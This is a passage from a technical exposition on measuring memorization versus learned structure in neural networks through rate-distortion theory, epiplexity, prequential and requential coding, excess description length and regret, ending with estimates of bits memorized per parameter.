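De Rooij and Vitányi tested this in practice in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* by replacing Kolmogorov complexity with the output length of an ordinary compressor. They searched for reconstructions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidates. One test image, a black-and-white cross of 64 by 64 pixels with 377 pixels flipped, compressed to 3,179 bits. Distortion fell steeply as the reconstructions grew to about 260 bits, then levelled off sharply. The reconstruction at that point differed from the clean cross in only 3 pixels, while a simple filter that compares each pixel with its neighbours left 40 errors.

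The total code length, including the bits that correct the reconstruction, is shortest at the knee, so the knee can be found without the clean image. In theory the total should stay level beyond that point. In the experiment it rose, which made the knee easier to find, because the compressor encodes noise inefficiently. It used 2,736 bits for flips that a simple code could list in about 1,810.

Text was harder. De Rooij and Vitányi made 68 random changes to a passage from *The Picture of Dorian Gray* and gave the compressor the rest of the first two chapters as background. The best reconstruction still had 46 errors. For example, the noise had turned "learned" into "JeaFned", and the reconstruction read "yearned". With the background, a real word took fewer bits to encode than a garbled one, but the correct word did not always take the fewest. The background also reduced the code length of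 the clean passage from 3,344 bits to 1,746, much as a stronger general model reduced the 55 bits to 15 in the earlier example.

### Bits in the weights

For a network, a natural distortion is the training loss, here the number of bits needed to encode the training labels with the network's predictions. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, use it to define the structure function of a learning task. The data are inputs with labels, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and

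S(*t*) = min { L(*p*) : K(*p*) ≤ *t* }.

Here *p* is a rule that gives probabilities for a label, and L(*p*) is the total code length of all the labels under that rule. The rule must predict each label from that label's input alone. Without this condition, if a dataset listed all its dogs before all its cats, its labels could be encoded with just the two counts, and the rule would contain nothing about what a cat looks like.

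As *t* grows, the loss first falls quickly, because a simple rule classifies many examples at once. Once the model has captured everything the examples share, it can reduce the loss further only by storing the remaining labels, and each extra bit of model then reduces the loss by one bit. This straight part of the curve begins at the minimal sufficient statistic. If the labels are random, the whole curve is straight, and S(*t*) is about *N* log₂ *C* − *t* for *N* examples and *C* possible labels.

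Nobody can compute this function, so Achille and colleagues replace K(*p*) with the information in the weights, another name for most of a network's parameters. If a weight can take on a lot of random noise without raising the loss, a rough value is enough and it needs few bits. Let P be a distribution over weights that one fixes before training, and Q the distribution of the noisy weights afterwards. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(Q ‖ P), the average number of bits wasted by encoding draws from Q with a code built for P. Training can then minimize

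loss + β × KL(Q ‖ P),

where β is the price of a bit in the weights. If β is above 1, storing a random label costs more than it saves.

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) tested this prediction on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With random labels, the network switched sharply from fitting the labels to not fitting them near β = 1, and the information it needed to fit them grew in proportion to the number of examples. With the real labels, the information levelled off at a value that depended on the dataset but only weakly on the number of examples. This is good evidence that stored labels and shared patterns behave differently as a dataset grows.

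Allowing errors does not give an absolute count of what a network memorizes or what it learns. When P and Q are normal distributions and P is wide, the formula for the information contains the term (*k*/2) log λ², where *k* is the number of weights and λ is the width of P. Doubling λ adds one bit per weight, or a million bits for a network with a million weights, even though the trained network has not changed. Achille and colleagues also note that the split between structure and leftover variability "is not unique".

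### Complexity during grokking

Small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes fit their training examples quickly but succeed on unseen ones only much later. Researchers call this grokking, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats it as a competition between how quickly a network memorizes and how quickly it generalizes. The long delay lets researchers measure a network both before and after it generalizes.

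DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, applied rate-distortion theory to a network's weights. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on arithmetic modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. Each operation has 12,769 possible equations, and the networks trained on 20% or 30% of them. At each stage of training, they looked for the simplest weights whose loss differed from the original network's by less than a tolerance ε. To do this, they replaced the weight matrices with approximations that take fewer numbers to write down, rounded the numbers, and compressed the result with the program bzip2. The size of the smallest file that met the tolerance was an upper bound on the network's complexity.

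This bound rose while the networks memorized the training equations and fell as they began to generalize. Networks trained without regularization (pressure towards simpler weights) never generalized, and their bound stayed high. The rise and fall appeared at every tolerance tested, but it depended on good compression. The raw weights compressed to nearly the same size throughout training, because random values left over from the start make up most of the file. Rounding the weights was not enough to reveal the pattern in some networks.

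Later work supports the link between generalization and simpler weights without fully explaining it. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives a theoretical basis for measuring networks by compressing them, using a two-part code adapted to models in which many settings of the weights do the same thing. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) also finds that measures of complexity drop when the network starts to generalize, but its explanation of the transition in transformers is a hypothesis, not a proof. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the overall size of the weights at grokking was typically 0.42 times what it was when the network had just memorized its examples. Size is only a rough measure of complexity because small weights can still store fine detail, as DeMoss and colleagues point out.

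Modular arithmetic is also an unusually favourable case. One rule accounts for every equation, so a network that has found the rule does not need to store any of the examples. A network trained on letters can learn everything about how people write letters and still reduce its loss by storing the phone numbers in them. Its complexity need not fall, and a single total would not show how many of the bits store phone numbers.

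### What the information bottleneck leaves out

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, measures compression in a network's internal representation of its input instead of in its weights. If X is the input, Y the label and Z the representation, the method minimizes

H(Y | Z) + β I(Z; X).

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once Z is known, and it acts as the distortion. The second term is the rate. A good representation keeps what helps predict the label and discards the rest of the input.

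Suppose the encoder, the part of the network that turns X into Z, looks up each training photograph in a table and outputs "cat" or "dog". On the training data, Z holds at most one bit about the input and determines the label completely, so this encoder scores as well as one that has learned to recognize cats. The formula treats the encoder as fixed and doesn't count the information stored in the table. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, credit Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues with constructing a memorizing encoder that passes the classical test in this way.

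For *m* training inputs Xᵐ, their representations Zᵐ and a trained encoder φ, Yang and colleagues show that

I(Xᵐ; Zᵐ) ≤ I(Xᵐ; Zᵐ | φ) + I(Xᵐ; φ).

The first term on the right is the classical measure, averaged over the encoders that training might produce. The second is the information that the encoder contains about the training inputs. Kawaguchi and colleagues had already added a similar term to obtain a rigorous guarantee of generalization. Yang and colleagues prove that the second term is at most the average code length of the network's parameters. They bound that length in turn with the prequential regret, which is computed from the training run alone. The second term is therefore bounded by the first part of a two-part code, the part that includes the table of photographs.

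### Random facts in too little space

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, February 2026) proves a theorem about facts that a model can only store, because no pattern distinguishes them from non-facts. The facts are a small random subset of a large set of plausible statements. The model keeps a limited number of bits about which statements are facts, then gives any statement a confidence between 0 and 1.

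Let μ_K be the distribution of the model's confidence on facts and μ_N its distribution on non-facts. Guo and Li prove that, as facts become a vanishing share of the universe, the smallest possible memory per fact approaches

min KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N),

where the minimum covers all pairs of distributions that keep the errors within chosen limits. For the logarithmic loss common in training, there is exactly one optimal pair. Every fact receives the same high confidence. Most non-facts receive zero, but a fraction *q* of them receive exactly the same confidence as the facts. The cost is log₂(1/*q*) bits per fact.

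With 10 bits per fact, *q* is 1/1,024. If the statements pair names with ten-digit phone numbers, the model scores about ten million wrong numbers for each name as highly as the right one. Reducing these to about one takes a total of 33 bits per name, the same amount needed to store the phone number outright.

A model with too little memory to store every fact in full can achieve a lower loss by storing an incomplete description of each one, which some non-facts also match, than by forgetting some facts and expressing doubt about them. The model can't distinguish a forgotten fact from the enormous number of non-facts about which it has stored nothing. It can therefore give the forgotten fact moderate confidence only by giving all those non-facts the same confidence, and the loss on them adds up.

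No confidence threshold removes these errors without also rejecting the facts. More generally, if a system accepts any fixed share of the facts, the number of bits it needs per fact grows without limit as its rate of false acceptances approaches zero. The theorem does not rule out a model that refuses every statement or looks facts up elsewhere.

Guo and Li trained transformers with between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters. Consistent with the theorem, the transformers gave some other strings confidences as high as those for the strings they were trained to recognize. The divergence between the confidence distributions for the two groups was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the same losses. The match with the theory was imperfect because the confidences spread out when training put little weight on the strings to be recognized.

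They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 facts at a time, either random 13-digit identifiers or real book numbers (ISBNs). Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining sped up learning but did not measurably improve the final trade-off between memory and error. That result is weak evidence about the value of general knowledge, because the false ISBNs followed the same publisher statistics as the real ones, so knowing what ISBNs usually look like was of little use.

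Guo and Li also show that, for a given amount of total information, a model that holds more about general structure can hold less about facts. If the two are independent, the number of bits the model holds about the facts is at most the number it holds about both together minus the number it holds about the structure. But Guo and Li assume that the world is already divided into structure and random facts, so their argument gives no method for finding the division in a trained network.

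### What a knee marks

The noisy cross had a clear knee because the cross was simple, the noise flipped pixels at random, and the distortion counted flipped pixels. Without these conditions, the curve may have no knee. De Rooij and Vitányi found none for a photograph without added noise, where only the full image was a sufficient statistic. A curve can also have several knees, as the structure function can. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give an example that is nearly flat between error rates of 1/6 and 1/3, so doubling the permitted errors barely shortens the description.

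The curves that DeMoss and colleagues drew for their trained networks had no obvious knee either. They fitted the curves with logarithms, for which each halving of the permitted error adds the same number of bits, so no level of error stands out. Guo and Li's formula log₂(1/*q*) has the same form, although it describes pure storage and the networks had learned a rule. The two curves measure different errors, but a smooth logarithmic shape is evidently not enough to tell whether a model has stored data or learned a rule.

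If the curve has a knee, its meaning depends on how often each piece of information helps. Suppose 1,000 letters share a format but each contains a different phone number. The format takes 2,000 bits to describe and saves 100 bits in every letter. Each bit used to describe the format then reduces the total loss by 50 bits, while each bit used for a phone number reduces it by one. The curve has a sharp knee at 2,000 bits, with the format before it and the phone numbers after it.

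As with the repeated passage earlier, a number that appears in three letters moves to the same side of the knee as the format. If only one letter is in Dutch, describing Dutch grammar takes more bits than it saves, so the shortest code stores the letter's wording instead. The knee separates information that helps with many examples from information that helps with one. This often matches the distinction between learned and stored content, but it misplaces repeated private facts and rare general patterns. In real text, where some facts appear once and others thousands of times, the curve may bend so gradually that any dividing point is a matter of choice.

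So a knee reflects real repetition in the data, but the distortion measure determines which repetitions and errors can affect it. If the measure for the 1,000 letters ignores digits, distortion reaches zero once the model has the format and the rest of the wording. The measurement then leaves out the phone numbers, even if the network can reproduce all of them.

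## What can a learner with limited computing power separate?

Kolmogorov's models may take any form and run for any length of time, so almost all of an ordinary text can count as noise. A neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, and its training has to fit a budget. To reflect such limits, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* restricts the two-part code to models that run within a time limit.

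### A time limit on the two-part code

Let X be a dataset that some source produces at random, and let T be the number of computing steps allowed. A model is now a program P that can do two things within T steps: calculate the probability of any possible dataset, and generate random datasets with those probabilities. Let P* be the program that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E means the average over all the datasets that the source might produce. Then

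S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity of X, the length of the best model that runs within the time limit T. H_T is the time-bounded entropy of X, the average number of bits needed to encode X with that model.

For *n* tosses of a fair coin, a very short program gives every outcome the same probability, and a longer program does no better. The epiplexity is a small constant and the time-bounded entropy is about *n*. A source that sends either 010101... or 101010... has very little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy. High epiplexity requires regularities that take a long program to describe and save more bits than the program contains.

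P* is chosen for its average performance over all the datasets the source might produce. It therefore omits a phone number that happened to appear in one dataset, because storing the number would lengthen the program and save almost nothing on average. A real network trains on one dataset and may well store the number. Epiplexity therefore describes what a learner with a given time limit can learn from a source, and a network can hold much more than that.

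### Output that only looks random

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. Suppose it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines it, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few hundred bits plus the length of the generator. Neither fact helps a learner or an auditor who doesn't have the seed.

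Time-bounded entropy takes the learner's side. For learners whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that *n* bits of generator output have

H_T ≥ *n* − 2 − *n*ε and S_T ≤ *c* + *n*ε.

Here *c* is a constant, and ε is the largest advantage any fast test has in distinguishing the output from coin tosses. For a good generator, ε is negligible, so nearly all the bits count as random and almost none as structure.

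The proof turns any model that compresses the generator's output into a test for distinguishing that output from truly random strings. The test flags a string if the model encodes it in at most *n* − *t* bits. At most 2 to the power *n* − *t* strings can have codes that short, so the test flags a truly random string with probability at most 2 to the power −*t*. Because the generator is secure, the probability of flagging its output can be at most ε higher. Summing these bounds over every *t* from 1 to *n* shows that the model saves at most 1 + *n*ε bits on average. The total for P* is at most *n* + *c* bits, because the program that gives all strings equal probability achieves that total. The unexplained part alone takes nearly *n* bits, so almost nothing remains for the model.

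The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which follows from the existence of one-way functions. It also treats the seed as random. If the source always used one particular seed, a short program containing that seed would predict every bit.

There is no equally strong theorem for structure. Under the same kind of assumption, the paper proves that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. For a million bits, that logarithm is about 20, and the paper's estimates for natural data are far larger. So the evidence that text has a lot of epiplexity comes from measurements rather than from proofs.

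### Rules 15, 30 and 54

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values can form eight patterns, so there are 256 possible rules, and each takes 8 bits to write down.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes an experiment in which language models learned to predict the state of a random row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a cellular automaton rule. The dataset for each rule had 100 million tokens. Rule 15 produces periodic behaviour, and the models soon predicted it almost perfectly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. With rule 30, the loss did not fall, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and there was no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel and collide in partly predictable ways. Its loss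 fell slowly throughout training, and it had moderate time-bounded entropy and the highest epiplexity of the three.

In each case the first row determines the last one, so the conditional Shannon entropy is zero. A learner with enough time could apply the rule 48 times, and all three datasets would then be about equally simple. The experiment separates them only because the networks could not do this with their limited computing power. The theorem on pseudorandom output does not cover Rule 30. Researchers believe that Rule 30 is hard to reverse, but the experiment shows only that these particular networks made no progress.

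### What the time limit costs

The boundary between structure and noise depends on the observer's computing power, but more power does not always move it in the same direction. Another experiment with rule 54 compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that first wrote out the rows in between. On small compute budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total description length, and its epiplexity rose with the budget as the networks learned more about how the patterns move and collide. Above a certain budget, writing out the rows gave the shorter total, and both the total and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the network had found the rule itself. Much of what counted as structure for the weaker learner was a substitute for a calculation it lacked the computing power to do. For natural data at realistic budgets, however, epiplexity should rise with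 computing power, according to the paper.

The model part can also contain procedures that played no role in producing the data. In another test, a program drew a random table of transition probabilities between eight symbols, generated a sequence from it, and hid some columns of the table from the network. To predict the sequence well, the network had to read the visible columns and infer the hidden ones from the preceding symbols. Measured epiplexity was higher when some columns were hidden than when none or all were, although the program that generated the data did no inference.

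The order of the data can also affect epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. Both were higher for chess games when the final position came before the list of moves than when it came after. Playing through the moves to reach the final position is simple, but working back from the position to the moves is harder. Total Shannon entropy is the same in either order, and total Kolmogorov complexity is the same up to a small error.

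The amount of data also affects which model gives the shortest total description. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) write the expected total length for a model *p* and *N* labelled examples, apart from a constant, as L(*p*) + *N* × D(*p*). L(*p*) is the length of the model, and D(*p*) is the number of extra bits it uses per label because its predictions are imperfect. Suppose one model takes 1,000 bits and uses 0.5 extra bits per label, while another takes 5,000 bits and uses 0.1 extra bits per label. The longer model gives the shorter total only above 10,000 examples.

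One experiment tested this idea on images of handwritten digits that also carried a colour and a watermark, both of which helped to predict the label. The watermarks came from a bank of random patterns, so a network could use them only by memorizing the bank. As the dataset grew, the networks changed which features they relied on, as expected from minimizing the total description length. A memorized table therefore belongs to the model part of the description once enough examples use it, like the repeated passage discussed earlier, so epiplexity does not separate rules from lookup tables.

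A time limit also defeats the obvious way to separate structure from randomness in a single text. Sophistication splits a string's description into a program, which serves as the model, and its input. It requires the program to halt on every input. Without that requirement, the program could be a general interpreter, which runs any program, and the input could be the string's shortest program. Every string would then have the same small model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* shows that adding a time limit brings this problem back. An interpreter with a timer is short, always halts, and can run the shortest fast program for any string. Time-limited sophistication is therefore at most a constant, whether the string is a novel or a page of random digits.

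Epiplexity avoids this collapse by averaging over a source, and in applications X is the whole dataset. Because of this, it can't be used to answer the woman who asks whether a model has stored her phone number.

### The area under the loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs that run in time T, so researchers restrict the search to neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained one. Counting the bits in the weights would give a poor estimate, because a billion-parameter network trained on three sentences still has a billion parameters.

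A prequential code describes the training instead. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network and agree on the training algorithm, including any random choices. The sender encodes the first example with the untrained network, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their copies on that example, so the copies remain identical. The sender encodes the second example with the updated network, and the process repeats until the end of the data. The sender never transmits any weights, but the receiver finishes with both the data and the trained network.

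If P_i is the network after *i* examples and Z_i is the next example, the total code length is the sum of log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i). This is the area under the curve of loss against number of examples. The loss on each example is measured before the network trains on it, so during a single pass this loss works like a test loss.

This total pays for the data as well as the model. To isolate the model, researchers subtract what the same data would cost under the final network P_M:

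|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)].

The result is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits to 1 bit over the first 1,000 examples and stays at 1 bit for the next 9,000. The prequential code takes 2,000 + 9,000 = 11,000 bits. If the final network also needs 1 bit for each of the early examples, it would encode the same data in 10,000 bits. That leaves 1,000 bits for the model. Random data gives almost no area because the loss never falls, and very simple data gives little because the loss falls immediately.

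To estimate epiplexity, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* adds this figure to the length of the dataset when encoded with the trained network. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and using it takes about 2N per token. The paper limits the total operations for both, tries different network sizes and training lengths, and keeps the combination with the shortest total code length.

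### Why two upper bounds do not make a third

The subtraction relies on the fact that, up to small terms, the Kolmogorov complexity of the data and the network together equals that of the network plus that of the data given the network. Subtracting the second part of this sum from the total would therefore leave the complexity of the network. But researchers have only code lengths for the total and that part, and code lengths are upper bounds on complexity.

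Suppose the true values are 100 bits for the data and network together and 60 bits for the data given the network, so the network's complexity is 40 bits. We estimate that complexity by subtracting the second code's length from the first's. Codes of 110 and 95 bits give an estimate of 15, which is too low, while codes of 130 and 65 bits give 65, which is too high. Extra bits in the joint code raise the estimate, and extra bits in the code for the data given the network lower it. Without knowing how many extra bits each code uses, we cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

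A second gap is that the identity holds for programs that may run indefinitely but need not hold under a time limit. Even if a description of the network with the estimated length exists, recovering the network from it might take far longer than the limit allows. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* acknowledges both gaps and recommends the prequential estimate for rough comparisons between datasets.

The objection also applies to much of the research on memorization, which subtracts one compressed size from another. The difference is exact as a statement about the two models that produced the codes. In the earlier example, one model encoded the same sentence in 55 fewer bits than the other. But the difference is not a model-independent limit on how much information something contains.

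### A student that trains on its own samples

A valid code for the network alone would make the subtraction unnecessary. The prequential code is long because it reproduces the training data exactly, including every incidental detail. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this extra length by describing a network that trains on a different dataset, which takes far fewer bits to encode.

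The method uses two networks, a teacher and a student. Only the sender has the teacher, which trains on real data. The student is the network that the code describes, and the sender and receiver have identical copies of it. At each step, the student generates a sequence of candidate batches from its own probabilities, using shared pseudorandom numbers so that both sides can reproduce the same candidates. The sender picks one by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's probabilities, and transmits only its position in the sequence. The receiver regenerates that candidate, and both copies of the student train on it.

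If Q is the teacher and P the student, encoding the candidate's position takes about KL(Q ‖ P) bits, plus a small overhead. When Q and P agree, the first candidate will do and the message is very short. If some kind of batch is eight times as likely under Q as under P, the sender has to search roughly eight candidates, and the position takes about three bits. The total code length is the sum of these divergences over training, so it depends on how much the student has to be corrected. Neither the number of parameters nor the randomness of the data adds to it directly.

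Sending a model this way can be impractically slow, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence. But one can measure the code length without sending the model, by drawing each batch directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. Qiu and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training when the teacher trains alongside the student.

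They tested requential coding on networks with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. It used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as prequential coding. The whole requential code was shorter than the weights would be at 4 bits per parameter, which is about as far as standard methods can compress weights without much loss of performance. The prequential code was longer than the raw weights at 32 bits each, so it was useless as a description of the network. Even after subtraction, the prequential estimate was well above the length of the requential code.

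The code length needed to reach a given loss fell as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. Larger networks learn more from each example, which shortens the code. They also take more computing time to decode, and Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the saving to that, so the comparison doesn't hold the observer's computing time fixed.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a network repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens and used the code length to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on its loss on new text. The limit was lowest after about one pass through the data. After that, the training loss kept falling, but the growing code length raised the limit faster than the falling loss lowered it. This is consistent with memorization, in which the network keeps taking in information about its training examples after that information has stopped being useful on other text. The growth in code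 length may overstate the effect, because the code can never get shorter, even when the student forgets something it learned earlier.

The code also describes the student, not the teacher. The student never trains on the real text, so it can learn a phone number from the teacher's data only if one of the chosen samples contains it. A teacher may have memorized many such facts that rarely appear in its samples. If the teacher is the deployed model, the rigorous figure therefore doesn't measure what that model has memorized.

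### How the two estimates compare

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* applied the prequential and requential methods to cellular automata, two kinds of inference task and natural data. The prequential estimate was usually several times larger than the requential one, but the two ranked datasets in much the same order, especially within each group. This agreement isn't guaranteed elsewhere. The requential method took 2 to 10 times as long as the prequential one. As *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out, neither method gives a per-batch signal that takes little compute and that a network could train on directly.

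Under the requential estimate, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in every case, and over 99% of the information in the images was random to the networks tested. Qiu and colleagues likewise found the longest model codes for text, shorter ones for images, and very short ones for both random strings and simple repetition. They made only one pass through each dataset so that the networks would not memorize its random content. The ranking is therefore good evidence about what can be learned from these sources, but it doesn't show how much a network stores over many passes.

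By the definition of epiplexity, any model that runs within the time limit gives a total code length of at least S_T + H_T, so a measured total is an upper bound on the sum. The measured parts need not bound S_T and H_T separately, so even a valid code for the network does not bound its epiplexity, S_T. For example, the program that gives every string the same probability has a tiny model part for every source, including those with high epiplexity. A measured split is close to the true one only if the search has found something close to the best model.

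### Excess description length

The estimates so far concern what a source has to offer. A related quantity is about a particular training run. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, want to know whether fine-tuning, a further round of training on a specific task, teaches a model something new or brings out an ability it already has. They define the excess description length of *n* labelled examples as

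EDL = L_preq − *n* × L_test.

L_preq is the prequential code length of the training labels, counted the first time the model trains on each of them. L_test is the average number of bits per label that the final model needs for new examples from the same source. Training may continue for many passes, but only L_test reflects the passes after the first.

EDL does not count random labels that a network memorizes. Suppose 10,000 examples have labels from the toss of a fair coin. Each label takes about 1 bit to encode when it first appears, because no earlier label helps to predict it, and L_preq is about 10,000 bits. A sensible final model also needs 1 bit for each new label, so EDL is about 10,000 − 10,000 = 0. The network may still have memorized every training label. EDL leaves out those 10,000 bits because they don't lower the loss on new examples, so an EDL near zero is no evidence that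 a network has stored little. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL also fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the labels in tests on real language models.

EDL is zero here only if the final model remains suitably uncertain about new labels. If memorization makes the model confidently wrong and the test loss rises to 3 bits, EDL becomes 10,000 − 30,000 = −20,000. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average if no training step is expected to raise the loss on new examples. They note that training well past the best stopping point can break this condition, and heavy memorization often involves such training.

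When there is something to learn, EDL behaves quite differently as the dataset grows. In one of their simplified models, a task consists of K separate concepts, and one example of a concept is enough to save Δ bits whenever it comes up again. With *u* = *n*/K, the expected value is

EDL ≈ KΔ [1 − (1 + *u*)e^(−*u*)].

For 100 concepts worth 1 bit each, this gives 26 bits after 100 examples and levels off at 100 bits once the model has learned them all. Memorized random labels would keep adding 1 bit per example until the network reached its capacity.

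EDL gives little weight to rare patterns. A rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of inputs lowers the average test loss by only 0.01 bits, however general the rule is within that 1%. EDL also depends on how the network trains. A different learning rate changes the loss curve and often the final loss, so EDL can differ between two runs on identical data.

### Prequential regret

Yang and colleagues subtract the final model's loss on the training labels instead of its loss on new ones:

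R = L_preq − *n* × L_train.

This is the prequential regret, the extra bits needed to encode the labels with a network that was still learning them. For the 10,000 memorized coin tosses, L_train is close to 0 and R is about 10,000 bits. Regret therefore includes the memorized labels that EDL leaves out.

Regret also bounded the code length of a network's weights in the discussion of the information bottleneck. That bound holds on average, for a code built on the weights that the same training procedure would produce as the labels varied. The proof requires the trained network to give the true labels at least as high a probability as would someone who inferred them from the final weights, the inputs and the training procedure. According to Yang and colleagues, this condition fails if the network fits its data badly, or if it memorizes so strongly that the weights almost identify the labels.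 The theorem is therefore least secure for the networks that have memorized the most, and nobody can check the condition directly for a real network.

Their experiments instead test whether regret predicts the generalization gap, the difference between a network's performance on training data and on new data. They trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, batch size and regularization. To save time, they updated each network after each of 40 blocks of increasing size instead of after every image. Regret had a correlation of 0.92 with both the gap in loss and the gap in classification error, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. An earlier estimate of the information that weights hold about the training set had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08, respectively. Results were similarly strong for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Three of those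 networks had negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on any code length. All three fitted their training data badly, with accuracy below 25%.

### Regret minus EDL

Regret and EDL start from the same prequential length, so one can subtract one from the other. The derivation that follows is made here from the two definitions and does not come from either paper, although Donoway and colleagues prove a closely related result about regret. On a single training run,

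R − EDL = (L_preq − *n* × L_train) − (L_preq − *n* × L_test) = *n* × (L_test − L_train).

The derivation assumes that both quantities use the same *n* labels, the same prequential length and the same final model, and that all losses are averages in bits per label. Interpreting the result also requires assuming that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples and do not overlap with them.

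For example, a run with 10,000 labels might have a prequential length of 9,000 bits, a test loss of 0.5 bits per label and a training loss of 0.1. Its regret would be 9,000 − 1,000 = 8,000 bits, and its EDL would be 9,000 − 5,000 = 4,000 bits. The other 4,000 bits of regret are specific to the sample, because the final model encodes its own training labels in 4,000 fewer bits than it would need for the same number of new ones. For the memorized coin tosses, EDL is 0 and all 10,000 bits of regret are specific to the sample.

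The prequential length cancels, so the remainder depends only on the final model. It is the generalization gap in bits, multiplied by the number of examples, and anyone with the training and test losses can calculate it. Regret therefore equals EDL plus *n* times the gap in loss. For networks that train on the same number of images, part of the correlation that Yang and colleagues report between regret and that gap is arithmetic. The size of that part depends on how EDL varies between networks. Their correlation between regret and classification error does not follow from the identity. Regret also has the practical advantage that it needs no separate test set.

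The remainder does not always measure stored information. If the network that memorized the coin tosses becomes confidently wrong on new ones, with a test loss of 3 bits per toss, the remainder is 30,000 bits. This is three times as much as the labels contain, and the surplus comes from the network's false confidence. The remainder is too small if the test set repeats some of the training examples, because the bits the model saves on memorized duplicates then count towards EDL.

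The total also doesn't show how the bits are distributed across the labels. A remainder of 4,000 bits could mean that the model saves an extra 0.4 bits on each of the 10,000 labels, or 4 bits on each of 1,000 labels and nothing on the rest. In the second case, a tenth of the people in the dataset might have reason to object, and finding them would take a separate comparison for every example.

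## How many bits can a language model memorize?

Morris and colleagues make such a comparison for every training example and add up the results. Their definition involves the training data X, the trained model M and the source Θ that produced the data. Everything the model holds about the data is the mutual information

I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M).

Unintended memorization is the same difference for someone who also knows the source:

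H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, M).

The rest of I(X; M) counts as generalization.

In the example of the 1,000 letters, the format takes 2,000 bits to describe and each letter contains a 33-bit phone number. A model that has learned the format and ten of the numbers holds 2,330 bits about the letters. Someone who knows how such letters are written already knows the format, so they would learn only the 330 bits in the ten numbers from the model. Those 330 bits are unintended memorization, and the other 2,000 are generalization.

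### From entropies to code lengths

Entropies average over all the datasets that a source might produce. For one particular text *x*, source θ and model *m*, the definition uses Kolmogorov complexity instead:

K(*x* | θ) − K(*x* | θ, *m*).

This is how many bits the model cuts from the shortest description of *x* for someone who already has θ. Morris and colleagues prove that, for independent examples, its average differs from the entropy version by at most a constant.

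No program can compute either term, so the estimate uses code lengths. A reference model takes the place of θ, and its code length −log₂ p_θ(*x*) takes the place of K(*x* | θ). For the second term, someone who has both models can encode the text with whichever one gives it the higher probability. That takes −log₂ max{p_m(*x*), p_θ(*x*)} bits, and the estimate becomes

max{0, log₂ p_m(*x*) − log₂ p_θ(*x*)}.

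In the earlier example, the reference model needed 60 bits for a sentence and the trained model needed 5, so the estimate is 55 bits. If the trained model needed 70 bits, the estimate would be 0 rather than −10, because an additional model cannot make a text harder to describe.

This rule can overestimate or underestimate memorization. It can overestimate because it leaves out the cost of telling the receiver which of the two models the sender used, which is up to one bit per text. It can underestimate because the parameters might contain information that some program could extract but that the model's ordinary predictions don't reveal.

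### Strings with nothing to learn

To measure how much a network can memorize, Morris and colleagues used random training data, which leaves nothing to learn by generalizing. They generated strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. Seeing one string doesn't help a network predict another. If the trained network can be used to encode its training strings in fewer bits, the reduction therefore measures how much it has memorized.

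Morris and colleagues trained transformers with between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters from scratch, for a million steps each, on increasingly large sets of strings. A network memorized nearly all of the strings in a small set, but as the sets grew, the number of bits it stored levelled off. The researchers take the most bits a network stored on any set as its capacity. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits for each.

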